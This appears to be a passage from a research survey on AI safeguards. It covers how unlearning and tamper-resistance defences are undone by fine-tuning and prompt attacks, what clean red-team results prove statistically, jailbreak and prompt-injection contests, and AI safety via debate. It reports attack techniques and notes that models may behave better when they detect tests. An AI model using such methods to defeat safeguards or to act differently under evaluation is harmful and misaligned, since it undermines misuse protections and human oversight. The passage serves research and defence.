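| Editing the activations as the model runs | 64.7% |

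Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model advanced virology, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. RMU had mostly trained the model to scramble its own processing when the topic came up, and a small change to the weights or activations stopped the scrambling.

Most of these attackers fall outside the class that RMU was meant for. Its designers assumed an attacker who can't access the weights, and they had already reported that fine-tuning on the removed material undoes it. The optimised prefix is a more direct problem because finding it requires access to the weights, but using it only requires putting text in a prompt. Earlier tests had found the standard version of this prompt search ineffective against RMU, but Łucki and colleagues succeeded by adapting the search to how RMU works.

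RMU did stop attackers from reading the answers out of the activations, a cruder method than the probes used to test concept erasure. A model trained only to refuse such questions did worse on that test. But every other attack in the table that Łucki and colleagues ran on both models recovered less knowledge from the refusal-trained model than from the RMU model. A developer who judged unlearning by reading activations would have wrongly ranked the RMU model higher.

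### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again?

If a model answers questions about removed material after an attacker fine-tunes it on that material, it may have retained the knowledge or learned it again from the fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish these two cases.

They started with facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. After making the model unlearn all of them, they fine-tuned it on about four fifths and tested it on the rest. Knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help anyone date a particular battle, so a model that answers the remaining questions correctly must have kept the answers.

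In one format, the attacker fine-tuned the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: RMU, one based on gradient ascent, and one that trains the model on wrong answers. When the facts came from the model's original training and unlearning did little damage to its other abilities, the attacker recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

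That percentage slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge had still survived. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, recovering 88% of that score brings the unlearned model to 52.8%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered 27.8 of the original model's 35 points above chance, or 79%.

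They also taught a model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. Unlearning looked more robust for these birthdays than for facts from the original training. Many evaluations also teach a model invented facts, because it's easy to check that the model didn't know them beforehand. These evaluations may therefore make unlearning look stronger than it is.

### Forgotten images

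Image generators have the same weakness. Developers try to remove a concept, such as an artist's style, so that no prompt will produce it. According to Łucki and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues showed in 2024 that the leading methods only disconnected the concept from the prompts that named it, and the generator could still produce it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) describes later work that found removed concepts can return when someone fine-tunes the generator, even on unrelated prompts.

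In image classifiers, whether the knowledge comes back depends more on the attack. Ha and colleagues first tried to restore a forgotten class of images with fine-tuning methods that had worked on language models, and mostly failed. They then designed an attack around the way classifiers store classes, and it restored the forgotten class using a few of its images, sometimes just one. The classifiers no longer predicted the class but still grouped its images together internally. Ha and colleagues propose a defence that scatters these groups.

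Dehghani and colleagues went further, giving their attacker no real images, only the unlearned model and the name of the missing class. The attacker recovered much of the class from models unlearned with several leading methods, while other methods resisted the attack.

They also ran the attack on models retrained without the forgotten class. This is a useful control because a good image classifier can quickly learn to recognise a class it has never seen. The attack recovered more from the unlearned models than from the retrained ones for only some of the unlearning methods. For the rest, the recovery doesn't show that any knowledge of the class remained after unlearning.

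### Training against simulated tampering

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and fine-tune them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for this by running fine-tuning attacks during training. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has a simple safeguard and repeats these steps 750 times:

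1. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how uncertain the attacked copy is about hazardous text.
3. Change the original weights so that the same attack would leave the copy more uncertain.
4. In the same update, keep the original model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights *θ* that solve

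min over *θ* of *λ* · E[ *L*( attack(*θ*) ) ] + *R*(*θ*),

where *L* is low when the attacked copy is uncertain, *R* is the damage to ordinary abilities, and E averages over the attacks in the training set. This is adversarial training with changes to the weights in place of changes to an image. But Mądry and colleagues trained on the worst change their search could find, while TAR averages over attacks that the developer has chosen.

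The choice of *L* mattered. When *L* was chosen to make the copy predict hazardous text badly, training disrupted the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding uncertainty instead blocked the attacker's progress throughout the simulated attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B against 26 fine-tuning attackers in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, most of them using 500 steps. These are accuracies on the WMDP questions, in percent, with the results after attack averaged over the attackers:

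| Subject | No defence | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

RMU lost nearly all its effect, while the model trained with TAR still scored close to chance. TAR's resistance also extended well beyond the 64 steps used in training. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a model meant to be useful.

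TAR's results were uneven against attackers who trained only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates (step sizes) unlike those in training. An attacker who fine-tuned in two stages brought biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7% against a version of TAR that hadn't trained on that kind of attack. Adding a 64-step version of the attack to training cut this to 29.7%, and cut average accuracy across all 26 attackers from 44.9% to 35.2%. So a developer can patch a weakness like this, but only after finding it, and the patch doesn't protect copies that people have already downloaded.

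Because of a software bug, the test attackers shuffled their data only into orders already used in TAR's training. With the bug fixed, the defence still held for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps the result depended on the order of the data.

### Later attacks on tamper resistance

Kuo, Smith and Yadav re-evaluated TAR and a similar defence, SEAM, against attackers who had the weights but did no fine-tuning (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, May 2026). They tested versions of both defences that train a model to refuse harmful requests, so their results don't directly measure whether TAR removes knowledge. On one benchmark, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 5% to 26% with TAR and from 2% to 73% with SEAM. A prompt counted as a success if any of 96 attack settings worked.

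TAR did protect the model here, as the same attack succeeded on 85% of prompts against the ordinary model. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR against only 4 to 16 simulated steps of fine-tuning, so a version trained against 64 steps might have done better or worse. Still, TAR was trained only against attackers who fine-tune, and an attack that needed fewer resources got around it several times as often as plain prompting did.

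In broader tests from 2026, attackers have mostly succeeded. *TamperBench* (2026) compared 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering, tuned each attack's settings to each model, and found that defences added during safety training were largely unsuccessful. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested well-known unlearning methods on the WMDP biology material. Some slowed relearning, but only at low learning rates, and none prevented it once the attacker tried enough rates. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that attackers have consistently undone the best fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, and that methods which last longer tend to damage general knowledge and fluency.

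By contrast, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reports a defence that effectively prevented relearning of the WMDP biology material in Zephyr-7B, where a standard unlearning method quickly failed. The experiments varied how long the attacker trained and how many examples they had. If the defence also holds across a wide range of learning rates, it would be a clear advance on the methods that failed in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*.

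### Leaving the knowledge out

If hazardous text never enters the training data, an attacker should have much less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter flags documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, then either discards them or passes them to a small classifier that checks for hazardous content. The stricter version discarded 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data.

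The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word pieces) of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what the defences added after training withstood in the same study. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, a defence that scrambles activations on harmful text.

This result has two main gaps. All the fine-tuning attacks used the same learning rate, and later work has shown that this choice can matter a lot. The more basic gap is that an attacker can put a scientific abstract in a filtered model's prompt and ask about it. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions written to test this when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

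Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract. But when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text, every defence failed, including the combination. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right document could also read it without the model's help. That makes this attack less worrying for simple facts, but a capable model could still explain the document or combine it with others.

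Filtering also requires the developer to decide what to leave out before most of the training is done. Distillation lets the developer decide later, by unlearning a capability in a finished model and then training a fresh model to imitate its outputs. The fresh model learns only from those outputs and never receives the old weights, where the hidden knowledge would be.

Lee and colleagues proposed distilling the unlearned model in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept, tested on models of up to 500 million parameters against attacks of up to 500 fine-tuning steps. Filtering withstood attacks with 20 times as many steps, on models more than ten times as large. A distilled model could presumably also use hazardous text in a prompt, since it is trained to process text like any other language model.

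### Suppressing knowledge during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) provide the strongest evidence from that year that developers can improve on filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Every 50 steps while training a model on filtered text, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had filtered out. The model therefore missed most medical text and learned throughout training to predict it badly.

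An attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on everything. The attacker could choose the learning rate that worked fastest. These are the millions of tokens it took:

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
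| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, the attacker's job took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, with almost no loss of general ability. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, while RMU's stayed small. Suppression would be very valuable if this trend continued in much larger models, but four model sizes in a single domain are weak evidence that it would, and even the largest is tiny by current standards.

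The absolute budgets are small too. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's training data, and an attacker could process that many very quickly. Every defence in the study failed within the budget that Glarou and Jaggi allowed.

This result seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer expert questions about biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of medical papers, which can improve partly because the model learns their style. When they tested medical questions instead, the largest suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one after a much longer attack. By then, however, it had lost its advantage over a model trained with a finer filter, which removes individual medical words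 from documents.

### Why missing information can still be easy to relearn

A model with no trace of some knowledge can sometimes acquire it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that one step of fine-tuning can be enough to teach a model what a dataset contains, even when the model has never had any contact with that dataset.

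A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose the capability is to multiply any number *x* by a secret constant *a*, and the released model computes *w*·*x* with *w* = 0. Nothing in the model depends on *a*. An attacker who has one example, *x* = 1 with the answer *a*, can take a single gradient step of size 1 on the loss

½(*w*·*x* − *a*·*x*)².

The slope at *w* = 0 is −*a*, so the step sets *w* to *a*. The model can now multiply every other number correctly too, because *w* was the only value it lacked. A large language model trained on a lot of ordinary biology may similarly lack only a little of what it needs for some hazardous biology, which would explain why filtering slows relearning more in some tests than in others.

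The same paper concludes that a guarantee of tamper resistance must also restrict how the attacker trains, which a certificate about information can't do alone. This matters most for an attacker studied in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), who teaches the model a forbidden capability from new data that doesn't overlap with anything the developer removed. Removing more information from the model can't rule out this attack, because the attacker supplies the information.

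## What does it show when a red team finds nothing?

When a red team finds nothing, the result shows that those particular attackers did not find a flaw with the time and access they had. It can support a broader claim if they tried enough different attacks and would probably have found a flaw if there was one. Developers rarely publish enough detail for a reader to judge whether either condition was met.

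### How red teams choose their attempts

Benchmark red-teaming sends a system a fixed list of prompts, such as the 520 harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench. Anyone can rerun such a test, but the prompts don't adapt to the system's responses.

Automated red-teaming uses a program, often another language model, to write attacks and revise the ones that fail. It can try far more attacks than people can, though it often settles on a few that work.

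Human red-teamers follow hunches and copy each other's successes, so their effort is uneven. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Entrants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Four of the five attack templates that worked most widely each came from a single person, so the organisers might never have seen them if those four people had not taken part.

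A well-funded search can also miss what a later one finds. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic had built to stop its model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, offered up to $15,000, and estimated that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody found one, but some people extracted harmful information, so "nothing" here means nothing that met this definition.

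Anthropic then opened a demo to the public in February 2025. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, an unofficial summary of the company's announcement, 339 people made over 300,000 attempts. The system held for five days, then four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The invited attackers had faced an early prototype that refused many more requests than later versions did, so this doesn't prove that they overlooked the same flaw. But anyone who concluded from the earlier result that universal jailbreaks were out of reach would have been wrong within weeks.

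### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of making the system fail, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all come up empty is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

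*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 520 prompts and no failures, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, there would be no failures in 520 prompts less than 5% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same formula to show which failures a test of this size can rule out:

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
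|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | about 30,000 |

A test of 520 prompts without a failure is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. At 0.01%, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would still fail about 100 times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends converting rates to expected failures in this way, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in expected failures.

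### Strategies that nobody tried

The bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test prompts. Suppose all 520 prompts use two strategies, and a third strategy that nobody tried succeeds 30% of the time. The calculation still gives 0.57%, because it uses only the number of prompts and the number of failures. That figure may be correct for the two tested strategies, but it doesn't cover the third. An attacker who uses the third strategy has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

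Real tests have gaps like this. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a catalogue of prompt injections with six classes and 34 techniques, and reports that the usual agent benchmarks exercise only two to four of the classes. Adaptive attackers leave gaps too. On one set of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique every time, so its search must have missed many attacks that would have worked.

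A high success rate also doesn't guarantee that a search found many different vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison in which a search that only refined known successes broke 45.5% of cases and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored broke 40.0% and found 81.

Damianakis and Psounis therefore propose reporting coverage, the share of catalogued techniques that worked at least once. Their attacker, AUTOPI, works through the catalogue and reached over 90% of the techniques against the model Qwen3.6-35B, while no rival exceeded 65%. AUTOPI had an advantage because it searched with the same catalogue they used to score it. A red team that finds nothing has zero coverage however many techniques it tried, so it would also need to report which ones it seriously tried. Even a list that covered the whole catalogue would leave out techniques that nobody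 has catalogued yet.

### How many separate tests?

The bound also assumes independent attempts. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. If the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten and *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. The upper bound roughly doubles, from 0.57% to 1.1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Either way, *ρ* has to come from other tests, because a clean record contains no variation from which to estimate it.

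Published results don't always make clear what is being counted. Kaur gives an older example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, but didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would care about the rate per response, since responses are what they receive. Counting attempts also takes judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) leaves out users whose queries the filter refused 5% of the time or less, since they may not have been attacking.

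Attempts are especially dependent on one another in an adaptive campaign. An expert might send 100 messages, basing each one on the replies so far. If the opening idea is hopeless, all 100 are likely to fail. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would mean starting again without shared notes, using a different person or, for an automated attacker, a different random seed.

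The bound depends heavily on whether *n* counts messages or campaigns. Using *n* = 100 gives an upper limit of 3%, but that treats the messages as independent. If the whole campaign counts as one trial, *n* = 1, and a clean result is compatible with up to 95% of such campaigns succeeding. Five clean campaigns lower the limit to 45%, and 59 lower it to 5%.

For tasks with several steps, the meaning of a clean record also depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Evaluators start an AI agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. How many attempts could the agent make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%?

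The record is compatible with a success rate of about 9% at every step. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record supports a safety guarantee for up to 169 attempts at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the guarantee drops to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that success in deployment is never more likely than it was in the test, whatever has happened so far, and the test can't check this assumption.

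### Would the team have found a flaw?

Counting each campaign as one trial makes expert red-teaming look nearly worthless, but one clean campaign can be strong evidence if the team is good enough. Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model is unsafe, and that it is acceptable. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a campaign finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability that it finds one if the model is acceptable. After *n* independent clean campaigns, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

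[ (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀) ]^*n*.

A clean red-team result multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result from an unsafe model divided by the probability of one from an acceptable model. A ratio near 1 means that the result is hardly any evidence. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, the ratio for a single clean campaign is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, which lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A clean run of 520 fixed prompts is much weaker evidence if an unsafe model would fail on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. The ratio is then 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

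Kaur chose these rates for illustration. The argument assumes that only the two hypotheses are possible, that trials are roughly independent, and that someone knows both rates. If the team breaks acceptable models as often as unsafe ones, the factor is 1 and a campaign that finds nothing is not evidence for either hypothesis.

Measuring *q*₁ requires a positive control, in which the same team tests a model known to have the flaw, to see how often they find it. A team that misses known flaws would probably have found nothing in the target model whether it was safe or not. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none publish how often their red teams break them.

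The control also has to be about as hard to break as the target. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks from their contest and replayed them on other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although 44 others in the set had broken Opus. A red team that broke Qwen3 VL but not Opus could therefore wrongly conclude that Opus had no vulnerabilities.

A model may also behave better when it detects a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A control model that doesn't change its behavior during tests would make the red team look more effective than it is.

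### Different attackers, different results

A red team that makes more attempts usually finds more attacks that work. In the contest, attackers succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, with at least one success in every scenario. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

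*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier and larger contest, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 3% succeeded. But when the organisers replayed selected attacks, ten queries were enough to produce nearly every targeted failure in most models.

A red team's success also depends on its access. In that earlier contest, attackers who planted text in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for those who addressed the agent directly. Dziemian and colleagues showed their attackers the whole conversation and the exact action to trigger, which is more than most real attackers would know. They therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a single expert could exceed the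 average.

Evidence on whether people or machines make better attackers is mixed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks did better on most challenges, while people sometimes did better on tasks that called for creative reasoning. In Nasr and colleagues' study, human attackers beat automated search. OpenAI's GPT-Red had a higher average success rate than human red-teamers, though Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make it better in general. Averages are a poor guide because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, open contests attract inexperienced people and spam, which lower the human average, and an automated attempt costs far less than a human one.

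It makes more sense to use both automated attackers and human experts. *Render Before Reading* (2026) combined automated attackers with seven experts, who worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. Because different attackers may break different test cases, the evaluation pooled all the attacks they found and counted a case as broken if any attack worked. If no attack in such a pool succeeded, that result would cover more attacks than a failure by any single attacker.

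### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some methods try to estimate the risk at deployment scale from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query can be dangerous even if the model handled it safely when tested. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The method has three steps:

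1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend it to the number expected in deployment.

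The line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* by a constant factor, where *p* is the probability that the worst query works. Suppose the worst of 100 queries works once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Those probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying the exponent by 0.75 twice more gives −2.25 and then −1.69, so the worst of 10,000 queries should work about once in 180 tries and the worst of 100,000 about once in 50.

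In tests on Claude models from 2024, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts that accurate are useful when the failure may not have happened once during testing.

The forecasting method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt. In the misuse experiments, one model wrote all the queries for a given substance from the same instruction, so the first assumption held by design. If the test queries used only two strategies and an attacker later used a third, the forecast would extend the results for the first two and miss the third.

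Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same harmful requests. If a share *S*(*n*) of requests has succeeded within *n* attempts each, they estimate the share after *N* attempts as

*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) · (*n*/*N*)^*α*,

where *α* describes how quickly the stubborn requests give way. If 40% have succeeded after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, about 76% should succeed after 1,000. Forecasts of this kind missed the true figure by less than two percentage points on average, against 12 for a simpler method. They assume independent attempts and a particular spread of difficulty across requests. A completely clean record would give the method nothing from which to estimate *α*.

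Some direct evidence suggests that forecasts get worse when deployment queries differ from test queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts, but it drew its test and deployment queries from a single pool of 7,725. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), using different families of prompts for the test and the deployment raised the forecast error of a small model in nine of ten runs. The researchers had planned that change, and a new attack strategy could differ much more from the test prompts.

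An estimate of zero can also be an artefact of the estimation method. Parulekar (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, notes that some methods' estimates drop to zero when a failure is very rare, and proposes a way to score these methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

### Can success rates from different red teams be compared?

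Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. But the new attack's rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the established attack's rate on a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

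They also show that a judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks actually succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

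*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in tests of three older open models. Attacks that used rarely spoken languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when another language model judged the content. Many of the supposed successes on one model were just translations of the request back into English.

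The choice of judge can even determine whether a red team reports any successes. For a different attack, a trained classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while the language model judge counted 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so they don't say which judge was right.

A shared test avoids many of the problems with comparing rates from separate publications. Dziemian and colleagues used the same scenarios and judges throughout and hid the models' names from the attackers. Most models faced 130 to 160 different people, and the ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the rates, though it applies to the models as the organisers set them up, mostly with extended reasoning turned off.

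### What a red team can prove

One real success by an attacker in the claimed class disproves the claim that no such attacker succeeds, however many other attempts failed. Someone still has to check that the judge was right to count it as a success and that the attacker stayed within the stated limits. Kaur estimates the strength of such evidence from the rate of false alarms. If a procedure reports a reproducible failure 1% of the time when none exists, a report multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by about 100.

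A single successful attack doesn't show how often a system fails, but red-teamers often don't need to know that. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming from their criticism when its purpose is to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. The 2026 contest produced 8,648 successful attacks, including a family of nearly identical ones that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models.

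Sharma and colleagues' red team also found a fault that its organisers weren't looking for. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter flagged an answer as harmful. The filter had worked correctly, so testing it alone would not have exposed the error.

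## What does debate guarantee, and what must be true of the debaters?

If the debaters play perfectly, debate gives a judge the right answer to questions far too hard for the judge to solve alone, whatever a dishonest debater tries. Real debaters don't play perfectly, so in practice the original form of debate stops only lies that the opponent can find and explain. Newer forms also handle lies that neither debater can locate, but in doing so they reject some honest arguments. In 2026 experiments, debate training made a weak AI judge harder to fool, but only after researchers limited how much one debater could write.

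### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and both learn from the result. If training works, the agents learn to answer honestly, and developers can then use their answers without running a debate each time.

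Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters have narrowed the dispute to one point that is easy to check, so the judge doesn't have to weigh everything about both places. Both agents may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either of them to lie.

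The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues ran one small test of this claim with handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the debaters couldn't alter pixels, which made lying harder than it is in ordinary language.

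### What perfect play can settle

To study the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. If Alice makes one statement *x*₀ in favour of "yes" and Bob makes one reply *x*₁, Alice can force a win when

there is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁) = 1,

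where *q* is the question and 1 means that the judge says yes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go is an example. Without a debate, *H* could answer only questions that it can solve itself in polynomial time.

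A debate can reduce a big question to a small one. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. The judge asks her how many lie in each half of the range. The correct counts are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so if her two figures add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Bob, her opponent, points to a wrong figure, and Alice then splits that half of the range in the same way. After about ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add up pairs of figures and check whether that number is prime.

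The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers questions that a logic circuit can answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, its claimed output and its two inputs, which takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates.

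### Where the attacker class comes in

The attacker is the debater who argues for a wrong answer. In the formula, "for every" covers every statement an opponent could make, so the theorem holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. But "there is" means only that a winning statement exists, and the honest debater still has to find it. The theorem therefore allows any attacker but assumes that the honest debater plays perfectly, whereas adversarial training assumes a limited attacker.

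If the defender is imperfect, debate's guarantee covers only attackers whose lies the defender can find and explain to the judge. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the mistake in each of the ten rounds. If he guessed, he would choose correctly every time in about one in 1,000 debates.

The theorem also describes a game, not any particular pair of trained models. It applies at equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, and training may never get there. Irving and colleagues warned that training could go in circles. Both agents could learn to be honest and forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could go back to lying and win for a while. Irving and colleagues also had no solid argument that play close to equilibrium would be close to honest.

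### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tried the game with human debaters, some of whom defended wrong answers to physics questions. The dishonest debaters behaved like adaptive attackers. They dodged questions, or said something ambiguous and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano added a rule to counter each tactic. For example, one rule would let an AI debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made an ambiguous statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit.

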